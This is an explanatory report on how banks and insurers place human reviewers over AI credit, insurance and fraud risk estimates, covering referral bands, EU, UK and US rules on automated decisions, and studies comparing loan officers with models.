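# Human review of AI risk assessments in banks and insurers

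## How an AI risk estimate becomes a decision, and where people come in

In banks and insurance companies, human review of AI risk assessments means that an employee judges a model's output on a customer before or after the firm acts on it. The models estimate how likely a borrower is to default, how much a policyholder will claim, or whether a payment looks like fraud or money laundering. Lenders have used such estimates, in the form of credit scores, for decades. Many now add machine learning, in which software learns from many past cases how an applicant's data relate to the outcome. Law and supervisors usually call for a person to be able to examine the result and change it. Whether that person improves the decision depends largely on what they know that is missing from the model's data and on when they enter the process.

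### One loan application

Suppose a customer applies for a €10,000 loan on her bank's website. She enters her income, her rent and the name of her employer. The bank adds her account history and a report from a credit bureau, a company that keeps records of people's borrowing. From these data, the model estimates her probability of default, the chance that she will not repay the loan, at 9%.

To turn that figure into a decision, the bank needs a cut-off, the estimated risk above which it declines an application. The simplest cut-off is the risk at which the bank expects to break even. If the bank earns G on a repaid loan and loses L on a defaulted one, a loan with probability of default p has an expected profit of (1 − p) × G − p × L, which is positive only when p is below G / (G + L). If G is €600 and L is €5,400, the cut-off is 600 / 6,000, or 10%. The customer at 9% brings an expected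 profit of €60, and an applicant at 11% an expected loss of €60. These amounts are small enough that one more fact about the borrower can reverse the decision. At 1% the expected profit is €540, and a phone call is unlikely to turn up anything that outweighs it.

Many lenders set a referral band, a range of estimated risk around the cut-off in which cases go to a person. If the band runs from 8% to 12%, software approves applicants below 8%, declines those above 12%, and refers the rest to a loan officer.

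Before the officer opens her file, other people have made choices that shape it. The developers chose the past loans the model learned from, the variables it may use and the definition of default (often 90 days behind on payments). Their data are incomplete because the bank sees how the loans it granted turned out but never learns whether the people it declined would have repaid. Statisticians call this the problem of selective labels, and it also affects any attempt to measure whether people or models decide better. A model validator, who works independently of the developers, then tests the model on cases outside its training data, checks whether about nine in a hundred borrowers with a predicted risk of 9% actually default, and can block the model's release.

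The European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the largest banks in the euro area, held workshops on AI with 13 of them in 2025. According to *AI workshops with banks 2025* (2025), the ECB's summary of what those banks reported, none of them lets a model keep learning after launch. This keeps the model stable enough to audit, but a flaw also stays in place and affects every similar applicant until an employee corrects it.

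Risk officers, who set limits, approve exceptions and check the process, are responsible for the cut-off. The €600 and the €5,400 are forecasts too, and a bank that wants to grow may set the cut-off at 12%, while a cautious one may stop at 7%. A loan officer's decision affects one customer, but moving the cut-off by one percentage point changes the outcome for everyone whose estimated risk falls between the old and new values. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, wants boards to take part at this level. In its non-binding consultation report *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), it suggests that a board could prohibit some uses of AI outright, such as full automation of decisions in critical business areas.

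Now the loan officer calls the customer, who mentions that her employer is about to close its office in her town. The officer declines the loan. The model recommended approval because 9% is below the cut-off, so this is an override, a reviewer's decision that departs from the model's recommendation.

A colleague has the opposite problem with an applicant at 15%, well outside the band, but who has just signed a contract for a much better job. Approving the loan would break the bank's lending policy, so the colleague must ask a risk officer for an exception. Banks bring in a second person here because an employee whose bonus depends on lending volume has a motive to find merit in weak applications.

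The last chance for human review is an appeal. The customer at 9% finds a new job, sends the bank her contract and asks it to look again, and a different employee reopens the case. EU data-protection law gives people a right to human intervention in many decisions that a machine makes alone. Appeals can catch wrongful refusals but rarely wrongful approvals, because hardly anyone complains that the bank should have turned them down.

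### The same chain in insurance and crime detection

The process in insurance and in fraud and money laundering detection also consists of an estimate, a threshold and a person who reviews some of the cases.

| Case | What the model estimates | What happens above the threshold | Who reviews | What the firm learns later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer loan | Chance that the borrower will not repay | Refusal, or referral near the cut-off | Loan officer | Repayment or default, for accepted applicants only |
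| Insurance application | Likely cost of future claims | Higher premium, exclusions or refusal | Underwriter | Claims, for insured customers only |
| Insurance claim | Chance that the claim is false or inflated | Payment waits for an investigation | Claims handler | Findings, mostly for the claims it investigated |
| Fraud or money-laundering alert | Resemblance to known crime, or distance from normal behaviour | A blocked payment or an alert | Alert investigator | Customers' reports of fraud; on laundering, often nothing |

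All four employees are reviewers who judge a model's output on individual cases, but their situations differ in ways that affect how well they can do it. An underwriter can respond to a doubtful estimate by adjusting the price, while a loan officer often has to either approve or refuse the loan. An investigator of money-laundering alerts decides whether to report a customer to the authorities, generally may not tell the customer, and so doesn't hear appeals.

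Volume also limits what people can review. The FSB describes a large international bank whose systems monitor more than 80 million signals a day, far more than any staff could read. An AI agent, a system that carries out tasks with some independence, looks for new fraud patterns and proposes rules to detect them. The bank's fraud analysts review and approve every rule before it takes effect, and each approved rule then applies to a great many payments. The agent has contributed to three quarters of the bank's card-fraud rules. Fraud losses fell by more than 20% in the first half of the 2026 financial year compared with the same period of 2025, though this comparison cannot show how much of the fall was due to the agent.

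### How many firms work this way

The European Banking Authority, an EU agency, reports that 92% of EU banks use AI (*Rising application of AI in EU banking and payments sector*, 2025). Machado, a member of the ECB's supervisory board, puts the share at more than 85% among the large banks the ECB supervises (*Technology is neutral, governance is not*, speech, 2026). Both figures count any use, including coding and document analysis, so they overstate how many banks use AI in decisions about customers.

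The ECB's workshop figures allow a closer estimate. Ten of the participating banks used AI for credit scoring, about 67% of the large banks that reported doing so, which implies a total of roughly 15. Ten used it for fraud detection, about 26% of the large banks that reported that use, which implies roughly 38. Singh, Schupbach and colleagues (2025), in *AI's impact on banking*, give the number of large banks in the ECB's 2024 data collection as 110, so about one in seven used AI for credit scoring and one in three for fraud detection.

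Even these numbers leave out many lenders whose decisions follow the same steps. Banks have long calculated probabilities of default by logistic regression, a fairly simple statistical formula, and Singh and colleagues note that it is still unclear whether this counts as AI under the EU's AI Act. The distinction makes little difference to the loan officer, who sees a percentage on the screen either way.

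None of the banks in the workshops, which ran from May to August 2025, used generative AI (systems that produce text and other content) for credit scoring or fraud detection. The FSB has since reported that banks in several countries use it alongside the risk estimate, to extract figures from a company's financial documents and to draft the narrative that supports the credit decision.

The best recent figures for insurers cover only generative AI. The *Generative AI Market Survey* (2026) by EIOPA, the EU's insurance authority, covered 347 insurers in 25 countries and found that nearly two thirds already used generative AI, most of them still at the proof-of-concept stage. Nearly two thirds of the reported uses are internal, such as extracting data from medical reports and supporting underwriters, according to GRC Report's *EIOPA Survey Highlights Rapid but Measured Generative AI Adoption*.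 The law firm DLA Piper adds that only 84 of the 957 uses involved agents, and that insurers expect wider adoption in claims, underwriting and fraud detection within three to five years. EIOPA (2026) also announced that 49% of the insurers surveyed had a dedicated AI policy, compared with a quarter in 2023. An insurer that sets up human review now is therefore probably doing so before generative AI reaches most of its decisions.

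### Who answers for what

Reviewers are responsible for the individual decision and the reasons they record. Risk officers are responsible for the limits, the exceptions and how well the process works. Model validators are responsible for judging whether the model is fit for its purpose, at launch and afterwards. Internal auditors check whether everyone followed the firm's rules, and report to the board. Banks usually call this arrangement three lines of defence, in which the business units that take the risk are the first line, risk management and compliance the second, and internal audit the third. The FSB says that the staff who monitor a model after launch should not be the ones who built it.

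These people need to understand the model in different ways. Machado says decision-makers should understand what drives its outputs, risk managers should be able to challenge them, auditors should be able to review them independently, and senior management should be able to take responsibility for their use. Machado finds that banks still split responsibility between IT, data scientists, business lines and control functions with no clear framework, and Singh and colleagues think oversight by the second and third lines may need further development.

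When responsibility is unclear, blame tends to fall on the reviewer, whose name is on the file. Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, cite a warning from medical ethics about the "moral crumple zone", in which the person closest to an opaque system takes the blame for its failures. A loan officer, for example, can override a model error in every file where they notice it, but only the developers and validators can remove it from the model. Unless the bank gives the officer a way to reach them, later customers depend on their own reviewer noticing the error.

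### In the loop, on the loop, in command

Supervisors have terms for how closely a person is involved in a decision. With a human in the loop, a person approves each output before it takes effect. The FSB's example is approving health insurance claims, where accuracy matters more than speed. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person monitors it and can intervene. Kandikatla and Radeljić put financial fraud detection in this category because payments cannot wait for a person to review them. A human in command decides how much the system may do, as a board does when it forbids automated refusals of business loans.

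The FSB lists further forms of human involvement. In what it calls "AI-in-the-loop", people make the decision while software monitors and warns them, for instance when a credit model's accuracy drops. A kill switch lets staff stop a trading algorithm. Contestability means a customer can appeal against a refused loan.

One lender will normally use several of these together. The bank's staff are on the loop for the applicant at 3%, and a loan officer is in the loop for the customer at 9%, so the labels fit steps in a process better than firms. Nine banks answered the ECB's question about credit scoring. At four, AI supports a human decision, one reviews the AI's decisions manually, one has no human in the loop, and three chose "other". Small consumer loans sometimes go through automatically. Banks also use the labels loosely, and at some "human in the loop" meant only that an employee would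 explain the decision if the customer asked. The FSB's test for meaningful oversight is whether the person has the ability, authority and incentive to intervene, and an employee who can only explain a refusal has no authority over it.

### What a reviewer knows, and how trust goes wrong

The main argument for putting a loan officer in the loop is that the officer can learn things the model can't. Models use hard information, which is recorded in figures, such as a salary of €2,800 a month. Officers can also use soft information, which comes from conversation, context and impression, such as a remark that an office is about to close. When a lender feeds cash-flow data into the model, some facts that an officer once had to ask about become hard information, and the officer's advantage shrinks. Some soft information is also not worth having, since an impression that somebody is reliable may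 reflect how they manage money or merely how they speak.

Reviewers can also misuse the estimate. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a system's output without enough scrutiny, even when it is wrong, as when the officer sees 9%, approves and never opens the payslip. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a system's output even when it is better than one's own judgement, as when an underwriter sees a model miss one expensive claim and goes back to personal rules of thumb for every later case. Firms cannot detect either from the number of overrides alone. A reviewer who agrees with the model 98% of the time may be careless, or may be working with an excellent model. The FSB recommends that firms investigate both constant approval and frequent overriding, but they can only tell good agreement from bad by checking the cases against what happened next.

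### Designing the review with the people who do it

Human-centred design means basing a system's design on study of its users and their work, and testing it with them repeatedly. The ISO 9241-210 standard divides this process into four activities: studying the context of use, specifying what users need, producing a design, and evaluating it with users.

To study the context of a review process, the designer sits with loan officers or claims handlers and notes how many files they clear in an hour, which screens they open, what their bonuses depend on, and what happens to them after an override that turns out badly. If they have six minutes per file and documenting an override takes five, agreeing with the model is easier, whatever the instructions require.

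The resulting needs should be written as requirements that someone can check. For example, "reviewers can find out within a minute which documents the model did not use" can be checked more easily than "the screen is user-friendly". Besides the screen, the design has to cover the order in which reviewers see the evidence and the estimate, their training and workload, and how they report recurring faults.

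Designers evaluate the design by having reviewers work through past cases with known outcomes, including some that the model got wrong, and counting how many of the errors they catch. Asking reviewers whether they like the screen is a poor substitute, because they may well like one that lets them agree with the model faster. When reviewers miss errors, the designers return to the design activity where the problem arose. Perhaps the screen made the payslip hard to find, or nobody had noticed that reviewers never open attachments. The FSB wants firms to continue this work after launch by tracking overrides and using the patterns to improve both the model and the oversight. Among the banks in the ECB's workshops, a feedback loop from the experts who act on the model's outputs was still an emerging practice.

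## What the rules require of a reviewer, and what an applicant can demand

Three EU laws bind lenders, directly or through national legislation: the AI Act, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the Consumer Credit Directive. The UK has its own version of the GDPR, and in the US the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to tell declined applicants why. Supervisors' guidance covers reviewers in more detail, but a bank does not break the law by departing from it. Examples include *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for bank examiners from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the US, and the FSB's Sound Practice 10, on human oversight.

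### Five things a reviewer needs

None of these texts lists every condition a review must meet. According to an article in the National Law Review, the OCC's conditions are expertise, information, authority and capacity. The FSB adds incentive. Europe's data-protection authorities had already set out some of these conditions in their 2018 guidelines on automated decisions under the GDPR. The table takes each condition from a text that states it.

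| The reviewer needs | Text that states it | Force | Question for the firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | AI Act, Article 26: competence, training and support | Binding, from December 2027 | Can the reviewer name a type of case that the model handles badly? |
| Information | European data-protection guidelines: the reviewer considers all the relevant data | Guidance on a binding law | Can the reviewer open the payslip, or only the score? |
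| Authority | AI Act, Article 14: the reviewer can disregard, override or reverse the output | Binding, from December 2027 | Can the reviewer depart from the model without a salesperson's consent? |
| Time | OCC framework: capacity to evaluate, reject, modify or halt | Guidance | How many files an hour does the firm expect? |
| Incentive | FSB, Sound Practice 10 | Guidance | What happens to a reviewer whose override turns out badly? |

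The standards for reviewers' time and incentives come almost entirely from guidance. The "necessary support" that Article 26 requires may include enough time, but no law sets a minimum time per file. A bank that allows six minutes breaks no explicit rule, though a data-protection authority could still conclude that nobody can consider all the relevant data in that time, and treat the decision as automated.

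### The AI Act, from December 2027

The AI Act's human oversight duties apply to "high-risk" systems, a category that depends on what the system is for. The list includes systems that assess people's creditworthiness or set their credit scores, except those used to detect financial fraud, and systems that assess risk and set prices for people in life and health insurance. It does not include models that score companies or price car insurance.

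Article 14 requires the provider, the firm that develops the system, to build it so that a reviewer can understand its limits, notice when it behaves oddly, interpret its output correctly, set that output aside and stop the system. The design must also help reviewers stay aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. Article 26 requires the deployer, the firm that uses the system, to choose suitable reviewers, follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months and tell applicants that it uses the system to make or support decisions about them.

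A bank that develops its own credit model has both sets of duties. A bank that buys one depends on what the supplier built, so the FSB wants firms to check whether a system allows meaningful oversight before they buy it. If the software shows loan officers only a score and a colour, training will not give them the information they lack.

These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but that July the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027. They will apply to a system already in service on that date only if the firm later changes its design significantly, so some credit models may remain exempt for years. Until the duties start, EU rules on the review of credit decisions come mainly from data-protection and consumer-credit law.

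### When a score is already the decision

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. A lender that relies on the contract or consent exception must at least let the applicant obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

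Lenders long answered Article 22 by saying that an employee had signed the refusal. The EU's Court of Justice greatly weakened that answer in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's main credit bureau. A bank had refused a loan to an applicant with a poor SCHUFA score, and the applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA described its method in general terms but kept the weights secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that the banks made the decisions.

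The Court disagreed, holding that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a third party such as a bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to refusal in almost all cases. The Court also saw a gap in protection under SCHUFA's reading, because the bureau could say it had decided nothing and the bank could say it did not know how the bureau had reached the score.

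The ruling concerned a score that one firm sells to another, but its reasoning also creates a problem for banks that use in-house models. The test is how heavily the decision depends on the score, regardless of the score's accuracy. A court may therefore treat a bank's decisions as automated even if its loan officers are right to follow the model. The Court gave no percentage at which reliance becomes strong, so a bank that wants to show that its officers really decide needs evidence of what they looked at.

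### Explanations and the right to a second look

A mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated the customer's creditworthiness too low. In February 2025 the Court of Justice held that the agency must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the customer's data, in a form the customer can understand. Handing over a complex formula is not enough, but the Court suggested that telling the customer how far different data would have changed the result might be. If the agency claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must show the material to the data-protection authority or a court, which then weighs the agency's interest in secrecy against the customer's right to an explanation.

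The Consumer Credit Directive goes further for borrowers. It covers most consumer loans up to €100,000, but not mortgages, and member states had to apply their national versions from 20 November 2026. Where a lender's creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing of personal data, the consumer can demand human intervention. This means they can get a clear explanation of the assessment, including its logic and risks, give their own view, and request a review of both the assessment and the decision. A lender that refuses an application must tell the consumer about these rights.

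In the previous section's example, the model put a customer at 9%, and the loan officer declined her after hearing that her employer was closing its local office. Article 22 of the GDPR probably does not help her, because the officer based the decision on a fact the model never had. She can still demand an explanation and a review under the directive, which covers assessments where the process "involves" automated processing, because the bank used a model to assess her. Lenders therefore have to handle appeals even when a person makes the decision. The directive does not require a different employee to do the review, although an officer who has just refused her is a poor choice.

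Article 86 of the AI Act will add a right to an explanation of a high-risk system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It applies only where other EU law does not already provide such a right, so it may add little for consumer loans. Applicants for life and health insurance, whom the credit directive does not cover, have more to gain.

### The UK's test of meaningful involvement

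The UK rewrote its Article 22 in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, and the new version has applied since February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in taking it. In judging this, a firm must consider, among other things, how far it reached the decision by profiling, which means using personal data to predict things such as a person's economic situation. The Act does not otherwise define "meaningful", but ministers can settle particular kinds of case by regulation.

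UK lenders can automate more than EU lenders because the general restriction on automated decisions now covers only those that use sensitive data, such as health records. But a firm that takes significant decisions without meaningful human involvement must tell people about them, let them make representations and contest the result, and provide human intervention on request. A lender that believes its officers' involvement is meaningful may not set up these safeguards. If the regulator then finds that the officers merely confirmed the score, the lender will have broken the law in every case they handled that way.

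### US guidance and the OCC's four tiers

The US has no general equivalent of Article 22. Bank supervisors have instead relied on guidance about model risk, the risk of loss from wrong or misused models. In April 2026 the three federal banking agencies replaced their 2011 guidance, known as SR 11-7, which had shaped how banks validate models. According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the new guidance (SR 26-2 in the Federal Reserve's numbering) is most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The agencies will not criticise a bank for failing to follow it. They also withdrew their 1997 examination guidance on credit-scoring models.

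The April guidance covers conventional credit-scoring models but leaves out generative and agentic AI, which the agencies called "novel and rapidly evolving". An opinion piece in American Banker, *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, asks whether a bank could name the one person accountable for each AI agent in its critical processes without making a phone call first.

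The OCC filled part of the gap on 4 November 2026 with the framework for its examiners. "Super intelligence" in the title is the Trump administration's term for AI in general. The framework sorts uses of AI into four tiers, which the law firm Crowell & Moring, in *OCC’s AI Examiner Framework* (2026), sets out with the OCC's examples:

| Tier | Typical profile | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1, critical | Acts directly and with some autonomy; high impact; hard or impossible to reverse | Payment agents, real-time credit decisions, release of fraud holds |
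| 2, high | Acts directly or weighs heavily in a decision; human on the loop | AI-assisted underwriting, messages that an agent sends to customers, handling of money-laundering alerts |
| 3, moderate | Supports a decision; human always in the loop; reversible | Summaries of documents for credit memos |
| 4, low | No customer or financial data; no direct action; full human control | General questions from staff |

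Underwriting in American usage includes assessing loan applications, so a system that helps a loan officer assess the customer at 9% would probably fall in tier 2, and one that declines applicants above 12% within seconds would probably fall in tier 1. The tiers are illustrative, and Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026) notes that the OCC prescribes neither a scoring formula nor fixed controls for each tier. Examiners consider what a failure would cost, whether it could be undone, how much the system can do alone, how sensitive its data are and whether staff can trace its outputs. They give less weight to how sophisticated the technology is. For example, the OCC says a simple rule-based agent with permission to start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal text.

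Human review partly determines a tool's risk tier. A tool that summarises financial statements for a credit memo, for example, is in tier 3 partly because a person must approve its output. If that person approves every summary without reading it, the tool poses more risk than tier 3 controls are designed for. The OCC warns against reducing human roles to "a nominal click", and Crowell & Moring advise banks to keep records of approvals and interventions to show that the oversight they rely on happened.

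The OCC is unlikely to penalise a bank merely because a reviewer clicks through an AI assessment without properly reviewing it. The framework creates no new duties, and the OCC does not expect banks to use it to assess themselves. Since 2 November 2026, OCC examiners have been able to issue a "matter requiring attention", a formal finding that a bank has to remedy, only for an actual violation of banking-related law or an imprudent practice that meets a test of material financial risk. Laws on fair lending, consumer protection and money laundering apply whatever the framework contains, so careless review becomes a legal matter when it lets through, for example, a discriminatory refusal.

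### Reasons for declined applicants in the US

Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender generally has 30 days from receiving a complete application to notify the applicant of a refusal. The notice must either give the specific principal reasons or explain that the applicant can ask for them. The lender cannot just say that the applicant failed to reach the required score. Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026) reports that one factor in the OCC's method for assigning tiers is whether staff can trace an output to a rationale good enough for such notices.

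The official commentary on Regulation B covers the referral band, which it calls the "gray band". If the score alone led to the refusal, the reasons must come from the factors in the score. If the applicant passed the scoring stage and an employee then refused the loan, the reasons must come from the employee's assessment. If the applicant fell in the band and an employee declined the loan after assessing it, the reasons must come from both. The officer who declines the customer at 9% would have to record the closing office as a reason. A note such as "does not meet our criteria" would leave the bank unable to write a lawful notice.

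The EU's consumer-credit rules entitle a rejected applicant to a review, but US law does not. An American lender only has to give her the reasons for the refusal, which she can use to work out whether it is worth applying again or correcting her credit record.

### Sound Practice 10 is now final

The FSB published the final version of its sound practices on 15 October 2026, after the consultation that opened in June. All 12 remain voluntary, as DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) explains, and firms can adapt them to their size and risks. Practice 10 still bases the degree of human oversight on the risk, complexity and autonomy of each use.

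The changes mostly concern AI agents. CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* reports that the FSB now calls more intensive oversight critical in higher-risk uses and wants firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must ask a person for approval. The FSB also dropped its advice to treat agents as "synthetic employees", and instead reminds firms that agents do not reason like people and may interpret a goal in unexpected ways. A manager experienced in checking junior analysts' work may look for the same mistakes in an agent's work and miss others.

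In its June text, the FSB suggested compensating controls, including more human oversight, for models that are hard to explain. That advice is hard to reconcile with the five conditions, because a reviewer of such a model has less information about why it produced a given estimate. Additional reviewers can check the applicant's documents and compare past estimates with outcomes, but they cannot explain a refusal that the model's own developers cannot explain. The FSB also said that if the controls are not enough, a firm should consider a more explainable model even if it performs worse.

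Under the June text, firms may also need to tell customers when AI could materially influence a decision about them and what rights they have to an explanation or an appeal. Firms might also offer customers a way to request a review.

### How well applicants judge a credit decision

All these rights assume that applicants who receive an explanation can tell whether something went wrong. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how UK financial firms treat their customers, tested this in an online experiment with 8,860 adults. Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (*Credit where credit is due*, 2025) used the FCA's credit files to build a simple model that predicted who would miss a payment within 12 months. They then based five imaginary credit card applications on the model.

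The model had correctly approved one application, correctly refused one, and wrongly refused three. In one wrongful refusal, it had used a debt-collection record that the applicant did not have. In another, it had considered only debt collection and ignored the applicant's other data, including an income of £180,000. In the third, it had ignored an income of £280,000. Participants imagined being the applicant and accepted or challenged each decision. They knew that the model could make errors, and they earned money for every right answer.

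Each participant saw one of four explanations, assigned at random. One group got the simplest, an overview of all the data available to the model, with its sources and the average for past applicants. A second group saw only the factors the model had used, with their importance and their effect on the result. A third saw those factors together with the sources and averages, and the fourth saw all that plus the model's exact rule. *Annex. Credit where credit is due* (2025) shows that, for the approved applicant, the rule amounted to accepting anyone with no debt-collection accounts and no late payments in the past 24 months.

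The table gives the share of correct judgements, and of two opinions, among people who saw the overview. The other columns show the difference in percentage points.

| | Data overview | Factors used | Factors, sources and averages | The same, plus the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five decisions | 82% | −3 | −4 | −7 |
| Correct approval | 96% | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| Correct refusal | 94% | +1 | 0 | 0 |
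| Refusal based on wrong data | 92% | +2 | +2 | 0 |
| Refusal based on one factor | 77% | −6 | −6 | −18 |
| Refusal that left out income | 51% | −11 | −15 | −20 |
| Confident of challenging a wrong decision | 72% | +6 | +4 | +4 |
| Found the information sufficient | 62% | +12 | +13 | +16 |

Participants were very good at noticing wrong data about themselves, whichever explanation they saw. They were much worse at noticing bad logic, especially when the explanation told them more about that logic. About three in ten of those who saw the rule challenged the refusal that left out the £280,000 income, compared with half of those who saw the overview. People who saw the overview accepted the correct refusal as often as the others did, so they were not simply challenging everything.

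Belton and colleagues offer two possible reasons. More information may make an error harder to find, or people who learn the rule may check whether the model followed it and forget to ask whether the rule makes sense. The second reason fits the results for the group that saw the rule, which did worst on the two cases where the model had followed a bad rule.

This is uncomfortable for lenders trying to comply with the Dun & Bradstreet ruling. A statement that different data would have changed the result resembles the rule that participants saw in the experiment. It tells applicants what to improve before applying again but may also lead them to accept a rule they ought to question. The experiment did not test that kind of statement, so the parallel is only suggestive. A lender could lower the risk by also listing the data that the model had available but did not use.

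The effects may differ in size for real applicants. Three of the five decisions were wrong, a far higher share than any lender would tolerate, and the incomes were so high that common sense was enough to raise doubts. The study counted a decision as correct if it matched the researchers' own simplified predictions. Every group received an explanation, so the study compares kinds of explanation but cannot show whether explaining helps at all. It also included no wrongful approvals.

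Applicants in the experiment were told that the tool did not decide alone and that it helped credit card officers find riskier applications. Afterwards, only 46% of those shown the overview could pick out the description of the algorithm as something that flags high-risk profiles for manual review, and the share was 12 points lower among those who saw the rule. Applicants who do not realise that an employee was involved can hardly ask what the employee did. Belton and colleagues advise against relying on people's own reports of how well they understand an explanation. A lender could instead give test readers its refusal letter along with a few wrong decisions, and count how many of those decisions they challenge.

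## What loan officers add to a model and what they take away

Law and supervisors want a person to be able to change a model's result, but this helps the lender and its customers only if the changes tend to improve it. Economists have tested this on real loans in the US and China, with mixed results. In two studies, a model outperformed the loan officers. In two others, lenders did better when staff could depart from a model's recommendation. A fifth found no difference until the pandemic, when the loans that people had approved performed better.

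The studies disagree partly because they compared different things. Some compared a model's decisions with those of a person who had not seen the model's estimate. Others tested whether outcomes improved when a person could override the model's recommendation. The second setup matches that of a bank with a referral band, but the first shows most clearly why people make mistakes.

### Car loans assigned at random

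Dealers arrange 90% of car loans in the US, according to Khoei (2025) in *When Models Fail*. The dealer sends the customer's application to several lenders, and at each one an underwriter or a computer program decides whether to lend and at what rate.

Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2025), in *Rise of the Machines*, analysed an experiment in this market that randomly assigned applications to human underwriters or an automated system. Lenders normally send the harder applications to people, so without random assignment people would look worse than they are. The automated system's loans earned 10.2% more profit and had a 6.8% lower default rate. If 50 in every 1,000 of the underwriters' borrowers had defaulted, about 47 in every 1,000 of the system's would have. In an earlier version of the paper (2020), they report a sample of 140,000 applications and higher interest rates on the automated loans,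 so part of the extra profit came from the higher interest.

The underwriters and the software did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans. As loans became riskier or more complex, the underwriters' results fell sharply while the software's stayed fairly stable. This is a problem for lenders that send their hardest cases to people.

One explanation is that the underwriters could not combine many figures at once. Jansen and colleagues explain that, to make pricing simpler, the employer gave them guidelines on how to value risk factors such as credit score and income. The other explanation is an agency conflict, in which an employee's interests differ from the employer's. Several lenders bid for the same loan, so an underwriter who lowers the price slightly wins more loans. The gap between people and software was wider at underwriting thresholds where such conflicts were more likely.

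The experiment's main weakness for this report is that it cannot show what underwriters would have done with a recommendation, because they worked from guidelines and did not see the system's price. Underwriters in this market also tend to deal with the dealer instead of the borrower, so they have little chance to learn anything the model lacks. Khoei also points out that the experiment covers only a period of stable economic conditions.

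### How much of the file an officer uses

*Assessing Human Information Processing in Lending Decisions* (Liu, 2020) examines why loan officers do worse than a model. It uses data from a large Chinese lender to small businesses, which provided every piece of hard information its officers saw, a rare advantage for such a study. The lender also assigned borrowers to officers at random. Officers read a borrower's personal details and accounts, made phone calls, and then decided mainly how much to lend. According to an earlier version of the paper, the data cover more than 30,000 loan contracts from 2011 to 2015.

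Liu trained a model on some of the loans to predict repayment, then used the remaining loans to calculate how profit would have changed if the lender had given the larger amounts to the borrowers the model rated most likely to repay. Profit would have risen by at least 38%.

To see what the officers were missing, Liu built a model of how each officer used the file. In the repayment model, 147 variables had strong predictive power, while the officers used between 25 and 56. The officers also gave each variable a fixed weight, regardless of the others. Fixed weights reproduce 83% to 92% of the variation in how officers used hard information, but only 66% of the variation in the repayment model's predictions. Much of the repayment model's advantage came from combinations of variables, for example when high debt matters in one kind of business and hardly at all in another.

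Officers also overreacted to large negative figures in borrowers' accounts. Such figures were more common among borrowers who defaulted (28.1%) than among those who repaid (15.8%), but officers overestimated the risk and lent too little to borrowers who had them.

The same alarming numbers made officers better at asking questions. A jump in cash flow may come from a growing business or from a single unusual payment, and an officer can find out which with a phone call. Liu measured soft information as the part of each lending decision that the officer's use of the file could not explain, and this part strongly predicted loan outcomes. The officers gathered new information well, although they weighed the information already in the file poorly.

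Liu then trained a model only on loans handled by the officers who were best at gathering soft information. Some variables in the file correlate with what those officers had learned, so the model picked up part of their knowledge. This model made better decisions than either the officers or the original model.

The 38% figure is a calculation that depends on an estimate of how borrowers would have behaved with a larger or smaller loan, because the lender never made loans on these terms. The model also only redistributed money among borrowers who had already received a loan, so the result does not show that a lender could choose its borrowers without officers.

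### A slider for suppliers

Businesses often let their customers pay weeks after delivery, which is an interest-free loan known as trade credit. Costello, Down and Mehta (2019), in *Machine + Man*, ran an experiment with 428 suppliers who sold on credit to nearly 500,000 businesses. The suppliers all subscribed to Credit2B, a platform that collects members' payment records every month. Its neural network predicts whether a business will pay late and recommends a credit line, the most a supplier should let the business owe. Many suppliers limited how far their staff could depart from the recommended credit line.

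At the end of November 2018, half of the suppliers, chosen at random, received a new slider on their screens. It started at the recommended credit line, with instructions to move it up or down to reflect their expertise and private information. The gap between the amounts lent and the recommended amounts grew by 18% more among these suppliers than among the rest. They made many small cuts and a few large increases, and did not lend more in total.

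Over the next two months, the share of customers' debt that became overdue fell by 13% more among suppliers with the slider. Their customers' credit scores from Experian, a credit bureau that does not use Credit2B's lending data, improved by two to three points more on a 0-to-100 scale.

Nearly all of the gain in payments came from private companies with no account on Facebook, Twitter or LinkedIn. For listed companies, and for private ones that were on social media, suppliers without the slider did as well as those with it. The model evidently had enough public information about these businesses to make the supplier's own knowledge redundant.

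Staff with the slider did worse than the model on customers that many suppliers competed over, and late payments rose. But total orders at the suppliers with the slider also grew by 68% more than at the others. Costello and colleagues suggest that staff accepted more risk to win business, while the model was trained only to predict late payment. The study did not measure how profitable the extra orders were, so it can't show whether those decisions were bad.

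Two months is a short time to judge credit. The platform did not store the slider positions, so Costello and colleagues had to infer them from the amounts lent. They did not register in advance which groups of customers they would compare, although they also later used a machine-learning method to find the groups with the largest effects. Costello sits on the platform's advisory board. The suppliers without the slider also departed from the recommendations, so the experiment compares more discretion with less.

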